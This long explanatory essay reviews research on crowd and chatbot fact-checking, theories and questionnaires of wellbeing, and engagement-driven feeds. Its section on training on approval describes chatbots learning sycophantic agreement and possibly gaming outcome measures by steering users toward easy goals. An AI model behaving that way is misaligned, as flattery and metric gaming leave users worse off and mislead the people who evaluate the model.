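Allen and colleagues used the same 207 articles to see whether ordinary people could do the fact-checkers' job. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated their accuracy without research. Half also saw who had published each article. The team then averaged the ratings within panels balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

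When the raters could see the publisher, the average rating from a panel of eight correlated at 0.58 with the average rating from the three fact-checkers. This wasn't significantly lower than the 0.62 correlation between one fact-checker and another, and with panels of 22 the correlation rose to 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the panels, because the average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.72. So the panels came close to the performance of a single fact-checker but did not exceed it. That is still impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, at a cost of about 90 cents for ten ratings.

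The researchers also tested whether panels could separate true articles from the rest. Given one article that the fact-checkers had mostly called true and one that they hadn't, a panel of 26 rated the first higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, but only 74% to 78% for those on which they disagreed, where a platform would most want a second opinion.

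Panels can do well even though their members often misjudge headlines. If one person is too trusting and another too suspicious, their errors partly cancel in the average (Cameron Martel and colleagues, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*). This is also why choosing better raters didn't help much. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but all-Democrat panels did not do significantly better than mixed ones.

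Martel's team reviewed the research in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (2024) and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Three of the team's four members had also worked on the 2021 experiment, so the review is not a fully independent check. Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook had chosen the articles, and their raters were not representative of the United States. Balancing a panel is also fairly easy in a country with two parties of similar size. The researchers warn that in other countries a majority could use its numbers to certify falsehoods about a minority.

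### Language models

Language models can judge far more posts than any panel, but studies differ widely on how well they do it. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had given each of about 6,000 claims. They scored the models by macro F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the claims that belong under each label and seldom uses the label wrongly. A perfect score is 1. Without help, standard models scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model scored 0.90.

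Neither number is a good measure of how well a model can judge a new claim today. The low scores come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced. Six labels also leave a lot of room for near misses, such as "mostly true" instead of "half true". The high score is even less informative because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model mainly had to recognise which summary matched the claim and copy the verdict.

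More helpful evidence comes from real use on X, where users can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, or Perplexity, a rival, and ask whether a post is true. Thomas Renault and colleagues collected about 1.7 million such requests from 2025 for *@Grok Is This True?* (2026). On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Later figures from the project, which Wack and Warren quote in *Fact-check?* (2026), cover 188 posts and put Grok's agreement with fact-checkers at 57.9% and the fact-checkers' agreement with each other at 59.3%. Grok seems to have been about as reliable as a professional fact-checker, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other on these posts only about three times in five.

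The answer also depended on which chatbot a user asked. When two chatbots had rated the same post, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false. Much of the disagreement seems to involve claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Wack and Warren took posts that Grok had rated in early 2026 and gave them to a Perplexity model. Its ratings matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. But of the 167 posts that Grok had rated mixed and Perplexity could resolve, Perplexity rated 100 accurate.

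Models and people agree much better when someone else has found the evidence. In *CAAFC* (2026), three people and several language models chose the stronger of two pieces of evidence about a claim, then used only that evidence to decide whether the claim was true. Kappa between the people's majority verdict and the models' unanimous one was 0.95. Models and people agree less about which claims matter. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), 12 models judged which claims were worth fact-checking, and the best reached a kappa of only 0.37 with a human annotator, or 0.48 once the researchers merged the two categories of claims not worth checking. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Similarly, the cancer specialists could mostly tell whether a post was misinformation but not how much it mattered.

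Besides agreement with fact-checkers, another possible test is whether people with different politics find a note helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning users of X all rated notes by the researchers' language model as more helpful than notes by human volunteers. However, people can find an inaccurate note helpful.

### When misinformation is rare

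In the earlier example of a feed with ten million posts a day, about half of the classifier's flags were right because it wrongly flagged only 1% of acceptable posts. Suppose instead that a classifier catches 95% of misinformation (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of everything else (its specificity), and that 1% of posts are again misinformation. Out of 10,000 posts, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

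Developers can easily miss this because they usually test classifiers on collections with far more misinformation than a real feed. In the cancer study, about 40% of the 400 test posts were misinformation. On a collection like that, about 93% of the same classifier's flags would be right. Pessianzadeh and colleagues then searched more than 133,000 other posts. They expected misinformation to be much rarer there, so they counted only posts that more than one model flagged.

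Using a second model can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. If a second classifier were equally good and its errors were unrelated to the first one's, about 78% of the posts that both flagged would be misinformation. If it made exactly the same errors, the figure would stay at 16%. Language models learn from much the same text, so the benefit in practice is probably between the two.

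Another approach is to check only the posts that people already doubt. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok called 51.4% of the posts that users asked about true and the rest false, excluding those with no clear verdict. If close to half of the posts are misinformation, about 95% of the classifier's flags are right. But this approach misses falsehoods that nobody questions, which may be the most persuasive ones.

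### Political bias in the judges

Many people doubt fact-checkers for political reasons. In a poll that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. Researchers can test part of this suspicion with balanced panels.

MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a *Nature* paper from the same year in which Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users. Half had shared #Trump2020 in October 2020, and half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The researchers also checked which news sites each group had linked to before the election. Eight fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, and so did politically balanced groups of lay people. The Trump group had shared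 about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group by both sets of ratings.

The difference remained even when only Republican lay people did the rating, according to MIT Sloan. A follow-up, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes, the system in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. The study found that Community Notes had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

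These results make it hard to argue that liberal fact-checkers invented the difference in what people shared. The gap in suspensions is also not evidence of bias by itself, because a neutral rule against low-quality news would have affected the Trump group more. Twitter may still have been biased. The data show which accounts it suspended but not why, and the study does not rule out that it treated similar behaviour differently. The sample covers only politically active users around one election, so it can't support conclusions about conservatives in general.

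The method also has limits. Because it rates whole sites, it can't show whether the particular articles people shared were false. Lay people of either party might also mark down a site simply because they don't know it, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since the fact-checkers presumably knew the sites better and produced the same result. Nor can the ratings show whether Twitter should have been penalising low-quality sources at all, which someone had to decide before a panel had anything to rate.

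### Who sets the standard and who bears the errors

Judges can be unrepresentative without favouring a party. Yee compared four classifiers, whose developers chose their labellers in different ways, and argues that such classifiers give too much weight to "epistemic elites", such as journalists and university researchers. Yee reasons that nobody can observe misinformation directly, so classifiers learn from people's judgments of a post's quality. These judgments depend partly on what people want from information, in Yee's view, so everyone the classifier affects has some claim to a say in them. In practice, a small and unrepresentative group usually supplies the labels.

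Yee also objects to the classifier of Chilean earthquake rumours, because the paid crowdworkers who labelled its data weren't a representative sample of the public either. So replacing journalists with lay people isn't enough if those lay people don't represent the public. Yee wants the people affected to be able to revise the labels, and even the concept, once they see how the classifier applies them.

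In the crowd experiment, a balanced panel of 26 lay people reached the same verdict (true or not true) as most of the fact-checkers on about 83% of the articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the rest. Replacing the fact-checkers with a panel would therefore have changed roughly a fifth of the labels on this collection. But the experiment doesn't meet Yee's main demand, because the researchers wrote the questions and the lay people had no say in whether accuracy was the right thing to ask about.

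*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) examines who suffers when a system gets it wrong. If the system flags an accurate post, the author loses an audience. A false post that it misses harms readers who rely on the claim and anyone the claim is about. A user who correctly reported the false post also has reason to complain if the system ignored the report.

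These harms may affect some communities more than others. Automated systems often begin by choosing which claims are worth checking, and some define these as the claims that interest the general public. A false rumour that circulates only in one immigrant community will seldom qualify, however much damage it does there. The systems then look for evidence, but there is less of it for claims that matter outside North America and Europe, where professional fact-checkers are concentrated. An error at either stage carries over to the final verdict.

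An overall score can hide all of this. Suppose 5% of the misinformation on a platform targets a small community, and the classifier catches half of that and 97% of the rest. It still catches about 95% overall. Neumann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring errors separately for each group that could be harmed. They also point out that correcting one unfairness can create another. After conservatives complained of bias, Facebook reportedly relaxed some of its standards for what counted as misinformation. This helped conservative publishers but left their readers less protected from false stories.

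### Expertise

Experts are still needed, because some claims can't be checked without knowledge that few people have. Adding more people to a panel only removes errors that they don't share. If most people believe that antibiotics cure colds, a panel of a thousand will get the question wrong just as a panel of ten would. The case for lay panels also depends on experts, because the only evidence that the panels judge articles well is that they agree with fact-checkers. Somebody who thinks the fact-checkers are unreliable can't use the experiment to show that crowds are accurate. Allen and colleagues propose combining professionals with crowds and software, and letting panel ratings move articles up or down the feed by degrees instead of sorting them into true and false.

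Experts can share errors too. Neumann and colleagues give the example of the *New York Times*, which reported, after American officials confirmed the story, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The newspaper later acknowledged its failings. A system that treated leading newspapers as trusted evidence would have supported the claim and perhaps flagged people who denied it.

Lay people and experts are good at judging different aspects of misleading content. Deciding whether the Tribune headline was misleading requires knowing what readers took it to mean and whether that was true. Ordinary readers are the best source on the first question, and a representative panel of them could answer it in an afternoon. The second question was whether a vaccine had killed Gregory Michael. Only medical investigators could answer that, and they hadn't finished investigating when the headline appeared.

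## What "wellbeing" can mean and how it is measured

A lonely user might talk to a chatbot for two hours a day, enjoy the conversations and want to continue, but see her friends less than she used to. The company that runs the chatbot could know all this and still be unable to say whether the chatbot is good for her, because that depends on what wellbeing is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is ultimately good for a person into three standard groups. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter in the end, desire theorists think what matters is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, are good for people in their own right.

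### Pleasure and pain

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued pleasures by their intensity and duration. The lonely user's enjoyment therefore counts in the chatbot's favour, but her mood during the rest of the day matters too. Suppose she is awake for 16 hours, and her mood used to average 5.5 out of 10. She now rates her two hours with the chatbot at 8, but her mood during the other 14 hours has fallen to 5 because she is alone more often. Multiplying mood by hours gives 88 before and 86 now, so she is slightly worse off even though the chatbot is the best part of her day. If the company asked only about her mood during the conversations, it would conclude that she is better off.

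The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know that they weren't real. A hedonist has to say that plugging in would make your life go better, but most people don't want to. The main reason they give, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is that they want to do things and not just seem to do them. (To keep duties to other people out of the question, the institute suggests imagining that you are the last person alive.)

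Hedonists can reply that this reaction is a useful habit of mind rather than evidence about what is good for us. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it, so someone who believes that writing a novel matters in itself will probably have a more pleasant life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is strong enough that nobody should dismiss hedonism after only briefly considering the experience machine.

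The lonely user knows she is talking to a program, so she isn't on an experience machine. But part of what she enjoys may be the feeling that somebody cares about her. If nobody does, a hedonist sees no loss unless that makes the user feel worse.

Hedonism also has trouble with people who have adapted to deprivation. Someone who has always been poor and ill may have learned to be cheerful anyway, and a hedonist must say that she is doing about as well as an equally cheerful healthy person. Hedonism has the reverse problem with a doctor who chooses to spend ten exhausting years running a clinic in a war zone. Unless her pride in the work eventually outweighs the misery, a hedonist must say that she chose a worse life for herself, however much she helped her patients.

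### Getting what one wants

The doctor fares better under desire theories, since she is doing what she most wants to do. These theories also explain what is wrong with the experience machine, because they require a desire to be fulfilled, not just to feel fulfilled. Someone who wants to write a novel doesn't fulfill that desire by hallucinating that they are writing one.

Theories that define wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences became popular largely through economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they could infer from choices. The same reasoning appeals to companies that run feeds and chatbots, because they continuously record users' choices.

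But it matters which desires count. If only current ones do, the chatbot is good for the lonely user because she wants to continue. Adding up all the desires she fulfils over her life has a problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated with an imaginary drug. The drug is free and gives you no pleasure, but it makes you want it very badly every morning, and you suffer if you don't take it. An addict with a steady supply fulfils a strong desire every day, so the sum makes addiction look like a good life. A company makes much the same mistake if it creates an urge to return to its product and then counts each return as a satisfied customer.

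One solution is to give priority to global desires, which are about how one's life goes as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicted to a drug, even if they could always get it. If the lonely user wants close friendships more than almost anything, the chatbot harms her by getting in the way of them, even though she opens it willingly every evening.

Global desires still depend on what a person has known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would be like. People who have adapted to deprivation are a harder case. They may know what they are missing but have stopped wanting it because they don't expect to get it. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. After enough years without close friends, the lonely user might honestly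 say that she doesn't need any.

Informed-desire theories try to fix this by asking what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. For the lonely user, those facts include what her friendships will be like in five years if she keeps up her present habits. Nobody knows this, so a company would have to guess, and it has a financial interest in guessing that she would want to keep those habits.

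The theory also helps adapted people less than it appears to. A desire theory counts only desires people actually have. If the lonely user doesn't want friends now but would if she were fully informed, finding her some fulfils no desire of hers, so on this theory it can't make her better off. Anyone who thinks it would make her better off has given up the desire theory for an objective list. Full information doesn't guarantee sensible desires, either. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

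### A list of goods

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. The Happier Lives Institute gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as typical examples. This view handles all three test cases fairly easily. The experience machine supplies the feeling of friendship and success without either. The person who has adapted to poverty and illness is badly off even if she is cheerful, because she lacks health. The doctor in the war zone has achieved something, which can make up for a lot of discomfort.

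On this view the lonely user has lost something even if she doesn't miss it. The conversations may bring her other goods, such as knowledge, but somebody has to decide how much knowledge makes up for how much friendship, and whether a relationship with a chatbot is a friendship.

Critics usually complain that such lists are elitist because they define what is good for people regardless of what those people want. Some philosophers answer with a hybrid theory, in which a good such as friendship benefits only people who want or enjoy it. This removes most of the elitism but brings back the problem of adaptation, because under this theory a person who has stopped wanting friends loses nothing by not having them.

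List theorists can also say that a view about what is good for someone doesn't give anyone permission to impose it. You can believe that the lonely user would be better off with more friends and also believe that it is none of your business. A philosopher can use this defence, but a company that has built the list into its chatbot can use it less easily, because the contents of the list will determine whether the chatbot steers her towards her friends or leaves her alone.

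### From accounts to questionnaires

Researchers can't observe wellbeing on any of these accounts, so they use proxies, nearly all of them questionnaires. Alexandrova distinguishes three traditions in psychology. One treats wellbeing as a balance of positive over negative emotions, another as satisfaction with one's life, and a third as flourishing, or functioning well in several areas of life.

The first tradition, which is closest to hedonism, uses experience sampling. A phone prompts people at various times of day to report how they feel at that moment, for example how happy they are from 0 to 10. In this tradition, something harms people if it makes them feel worse on balance over time.

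In life satisfaction surveys, people give a single overall judgment of their lives. A standard question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. In a similar measure, the Cantril ladder, people choose the rung they are on, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. Close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, collect life satisfaction data in national household surveys. Their methods for measuring emotions and a sense of meaning still differ.

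The working paper *Life satisfaction theories* argues that the view behind these questions is really a global desire theory, because being satisfied with your life amounts to having it go the way you want. The survey question matches that theory less closely, because it records whether people think they have what they want. Someone on the experience machine would presumably answer 10, although few of her desires about the real world have come true.

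Health researchers often measure wellbeing with the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire that takes about a minute. People read five statements about the past two weeks, including "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", and score each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. The WHO (2024) mentions a suggested cut-off of 50, below which a person should be assessed further for conditions such as depression. The WHO-5 can therefore be used much like a symptom scale, although its statements describe feeling well rather than symptoms.

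A WHO-5 score below the cut-off of 50 is only a reason to look more closely. ARK's *World Health Organization Well-Being Index (WHO-5)* (2025) reports an average score of 46.74 in a survey of young people in Northern Ireland, with 53.18 for males and 42.53 for females. A chatbot that treated every score under 50 as a sign of illness would therefore refer a girl with the average female score to a doctor.

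None of the WHO-5's five statements mentions other people. If the lonely user loses touch with her friends, her score will fall only if her mood, energy, sleep or interest in daily life suffers. Two hours of conversation late at night might well lower her score, because she would wake up tired.

Multi-part scales come closest to an objective list. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, built one around PERMA, five areas chosen by the psychologist Martin Seligman: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. They collected more than 700 possible questions, had three experts in positive psychology rate them for relevance, and discarded those on which the experts disagreed. They tested the remaining 109 on 3,751 volunteers from the Authentic Happiness website. The final version has three questions for each area and eight others, including one about loneliness.

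Experts therefore chose both the list and the questions, and the first people to test them were visitors to a website about happiness, who were already interested in the subject. However, Butler and Kern think several models of wellbeing can be useful, and they don't claim that theirs is the one correct list. They report the five areas as separate scores.

Separate scores help with the lonely user because the chatbot may affect each one differently. One question, reproduced in EdTech Books, is "How often do you lose track of time while doing something you enjoy?" Her evenings with the chatbot would raise that score, although a researcher worried about compulsive use could read the same answer as a warning sign. Her relationships score should fall as she sees less of her friends, but one of the questions is about how much help and support she receives from others, and she may count the chatbot.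 Even a scale based on a list of goods records only what people say about those goods. To find out whether she has lost friends, a company would have to ask how often she sees them.

| Instrument | Closest account | What counts as harm | Verdict on the lonely user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Hedonism | Feeling worse over the whole day | Slightly harmed, on the figures above |
| Life satisfaction | Global desires | Judging one's life to be worse | Harmed only if she thinks her life is going worse |
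| WHO-5 | Mainly hedonism | Less good mood, energy, sleep or interest | Harmed if she sleeps badly or feels low |
| PERMA-Profiler | Objective list | A lower score in any of five areas | Better for engagement, probably worse for relationships |

A company could therefore make the same chatbot look good or bad by choosing the questionnaire. It would also need a trial to find out whether the chatbot caused any change in the scores.

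### Stretching the scale

Suppose the company chooses to measure life satisfaction and compares two versions of its chatbot, with ten users each. All ten users of version A rate their lives at 7. Five users of version B answer 4 and the other five answer 9, an average of 6.5. Version A's users seem more satisfied.

This comparison assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, but people might say 9 only when their lives are wonderful. If each step up to 8 is worth one unit and the step from 8 to 9 is worth four, a 9 counts as 12. The average for version B becomes (4 + 12) / 2 = 8, while version A stays at 7. Version B's users are now more satisfied on average, even though no one's answer or rank has changed.

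Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that survey answers can't tell us which of these scales is right. The answers are ordinal, which means that they show who is happier than whom but not by how much. The problem remains if researchers try to estimate the happiness underlying the answers. They usually assume that it follows a bell curve in each group, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how spread out the group is). We can stretch the top of this underlying scale by replacing each person's happiness X with e^(cX), where a larger c stretches it more. The average for the group is then

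e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

This depends on the spread as well as the mean. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and group B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. With c = 1, the averages become about 2.1 for A and 2.7 for B, so B overtakes A. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. The ranking is safe from reversal only if the spreads are exactly equal, which is practically never true of real groups.

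Bond and Lang's argument would hold even if everyone used the scale in the same way, so it differs from the familiar objection that one person's 7 may be another's 5. In the published version, Bond and Lang (2019) also tested the assumption that people use the scale in the same way, and consistently rejected it. They also reversed the standard results in all nine prominent areas of happiness research that they examined, using transformations they considered plausible.

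### How people use the scale

Whether this matters in practice depends on how uneven the steps on the scale are. For *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) surveyed 1,127 people in the United States and Britain. After answering a life satisfaction question, participants moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had thought the numbers from 0 to 10 were. The sliders started in random positions so that the screen didn't suggest equal spacing.

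The researchers summarised each person's spacing as a number between 0, when all the steps are equal, and 1, when a single step takes up the whole scale. In their preferred analysis the average was 0.17, so the steps were only mildly unequal on average. People may not be able to report their own spacing accurately, but three other methods gave similar results, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

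Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates of how things like income or unemployment relate to it. If any stretching of the response scale is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that something that seemed to go with higher wellbeing now goes with lower wellbeing. With plausible amounts of stretching, about 25% can. The estimates that can change sign are mostly imprecise. Of the estimates originally significant at the strict 0.1% level, roughly 95% stayed significant at the usual 5% level under any stretching.

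Bond and Lang are right about what is mathematically possible, but most well-supported findings about what raises or lowers wellbeing still seem reliable. Findings about the size of these effects are not, because even mild stretching of the response scale can greatly change how large the effect of unemployment looks compared with that of income. A company could learn from a big enough trial that a feature makes users more satisfied, but it should be wary of any claim that the gain is twice as large as the loss from something else.

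The comparison between the two chatbots is fragile, because version B overtakes version A if the step from 8 to 9 is more than twice the size of the others. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, that is a stretch of only about 0.09, less than their average participant reported. A company can check for this fragility by comparing the share of users above each point on the scale. If version A has the larger share above every point, no relabelling of the answers can put version B ahead. Here version A has more users above 6 but version B has more above 8, so the result depends on the spacing between answers.

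Bond and Lang could still object that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by also letting people answer on a continuous scale, and got almost identical results. In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) propose using response times, since people far from the border between two answers tend to choose faster.

### Who chose the question

Equal steps on the scale would not show that life satisfaction is the right thing to measure. In 2018, the economist Andrew Clark and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring it, which Alexandrova and Fabian quote. They argued that it covers a person's whole life, that it is clear because researchers don't have to combine separate scores, and, most importantly, that it is "democratic" because people judge their lives by whatever they consider important.

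There is a serious argument for measuring wellbeing with a life satisfaction question, especially for anyone who doesn't want a single arbiter of the good life. With the PERMA-Profiler, psychologists decide that accomplishment matters and that religious observance doesn't get its own score. A life satisfaction question lets a nun and a stockbroker each apply their own standards. A lonely user can give her friends as much weight as she likes, without the company having to know how much.

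But respondents choose only what goes into their answer, and Alexandrova and Fabian object that nobody consults respondents about the question itself. Nor does anyone ask them whether a number from 1 to 10 captures their view or what their answer depended on, and they cannot challenge the experts. A survey would record only the 4 even if the doctor in the war zone added that her score is beside the point, because she never thought a good life was one that left her satisfied.

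The objection shows that letting people answer a question freely is different from letting them help choose it, as Alexandrova and Fabian tried to do with Turn2us. If the lonely user answers 7, the company learns that she is fairly satisfied with her life, but not whether she thinks her satisfaction should decide how strongly the chatbot encourages her to keep talking. The objection doesn't show that life satisfaction is a bad measure, though. People might well endorse it if asked, and the other questionnaires are open to the same complaint, arguably more so, because their designers made more of the choices.

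## Tracking harm to wellbeing in feeds and chatbots

Few users would fill in a questionnaire such as the WHO-5 every fortnight, and a feed has to choose its next post in a fraction of a second. Companies therefore rely on proxies they can observe more often. The most plentiful is engagement, which includes clicks, viewing time and replies. Companies can also put short surveys in the app, ask users what they regret or how they judge their use on reflection, and pay experts to rate conversations.

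In-app surveys get few answers. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues recorded 196 million items that people saw in their feeds over six months, and inserted a survey question about once a week. One question was whether reading the platform that day made people angry, sad or disgusted. The researchers had only 2,297 answers to analyse. People who answer may also differ from those who scroll past, and one day's mood is a poor guide to a person's wellbeing over a year.

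Regret seems closer to what matters, but it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define it for software that suggests places to go. If U is what a person gets from an outing minus the cost of getting there, the regret of recommending option k is

R = (U of the best available option) − (U of k)

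Suppose someone values a restaurant across town at 8 and the drawback of the traffic at 5, while she values a nearby café at 5 and its drawbacks at 1. The restaurant leaves her 3 better off and the café would have left her 4 better off, so her regret is 1 even though she enjoyed her dinner. The company sees only that she went to the restaurant and can't observe the evening she would have had at the café, which is why Uğurel and Yabe tested their approach on simulated travellers. If the company asks her about regret, she also has to imagine that evening.

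A company can also ask people to look back over the past month. This gives their considered goals more weight than counting clicks does, but a month includes thousands of posts or messages and a lot of life outside the app, so it is hard to tell what helped or harmed them.

Experts can rate a conversation straight away. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted answers on Reddit for effectiveness, warmth and their willingness to seek advice from the same source again. But they judged only the text, and whether advice helps depends on what the person does with it.

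### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can go wrong by assuming that longer sessions mean happier users. The usual defence of engagement relies on this assumption, on the grounds that people choose what they want. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

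In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and a click can come from either. The reflective self wants to look at posts for a while and then do something else. Until then, each post gives her a net value of v − W, where v is the value of the post and W is the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. After each post she still wants more with probability q, so on average she wants 1/(1 − q) posts.

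The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. With probability p the post hooks the user, who moves on to the next one without deciding to. Once the reflective self has had enough, she has to wait for a post that doesn't hook her, which means p/(1 − p) extra posts on average. These are worth nothing to her and cost W each. Over the whole session,

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

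net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the company gradually makes its posts harder to stop reading:

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

At p = 0.8 she looks at 40% more posts than at the start and gets 40% less benefit from them. Above about 0.91, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops coming. A company that maximises session length will push p up to that point, where she gets no benefit. Its data will show use rising steadily until people suddenly quit.

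The company could also have reached 14 posts by offering material that holds her interest longer. Raising q to about 0.93 with p at zero does this, and her benefit rises to 14 instead of falling to 6. Nobody can distinguish the two cases by session length alone. A charity running the feed would have the same problem if it saw only clicks.

Posts that hook people aren't always bad for them, since such posts may also be more worth seeing. If v = 2 + 0.4p, her benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, then falls to 9.2 at p = 0.8.

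Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the user's reflective self as her real ones, but their model doesn't show that this self is right about what is good for her. Someone who means to read only serious essays may be wrong to regret an hour of jokes. They also assume that the reflective self can estimate what a visit is worth and stays away if it is worth nothing. People who open an app out of habit don't do this, so they may keep using it long after the benefit has gone.

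### Training on approval

Chatbot developers similarly use people's approval as a proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this works well when a rater can judge success at once, for instance when the answer is code. They object to its use for questions about relationships and hard decisions, where the answer people like may not be the one that helps them.

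Training can widen this gap. Approval starts out as a reasonable sign that an answer helped, because people tend to like helpful answers. But training rewards whatever wins approval, including unjustified agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. If the lonely user from the previous section asks whether to skip a friend's birthday, she may prefer being told that she deserves a quiet evening to being asked when she last went out. Training on many such preferences will raise the chatbot's approval scores whether or not its users are better off. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less willing to act considerately in their conflicts with others.

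*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem extends well beyond flattery. It cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists using AI made early productivity gains but gradually lost expertise. Ratings collected after each answer would have recorded only the gains.

Both papers recommend that developers aim for long-term outcomes, though these are much harder to train on. A developer who checked on a user after six months would get one signal for perhaps thousands of answers. Chatbots could also learn to game the new measure. A chatbot rewarded when users made progress towards their goals could score well by steering them towards easy goals. Somebody also has to choose the outcomes. Anderson and colleagues don't commit themselves to any theory of wellbeing, but their examples, which include less regret, better relationships and more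 accurate beliefs, already amount to a short list of goods. They propose that users opt in, so at least the list wouldn't be imposed on anyone.

### Changing three feeds for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured wellbeing by questionnaire instead of inferring it from how people used the platforms. Stray and colleagues recruited American adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer to install a browser extension. The extension intercepted posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, add or remove posts before the user saw them. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included a presidential election.

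The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 participants to a control group, whose feeds stayed as they were, or to one of five ranking systems. They had chosen three of these systems through a competition among researchers. The table gives each system's effect in standard deviations, and asterisks mark effects that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking system | Change to the feed | Polarisation | WHO-5 wellbeing | Experience on the platforms |
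|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and outrage | −0.042* | 0.003 | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | 0.013 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
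| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.016 | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.003 | −0.038* |

Polarisation here means how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points, which would reverse some two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. (The 1.5-point change wasn't significant at the 5% level by itself, although the change in the whole index was.)

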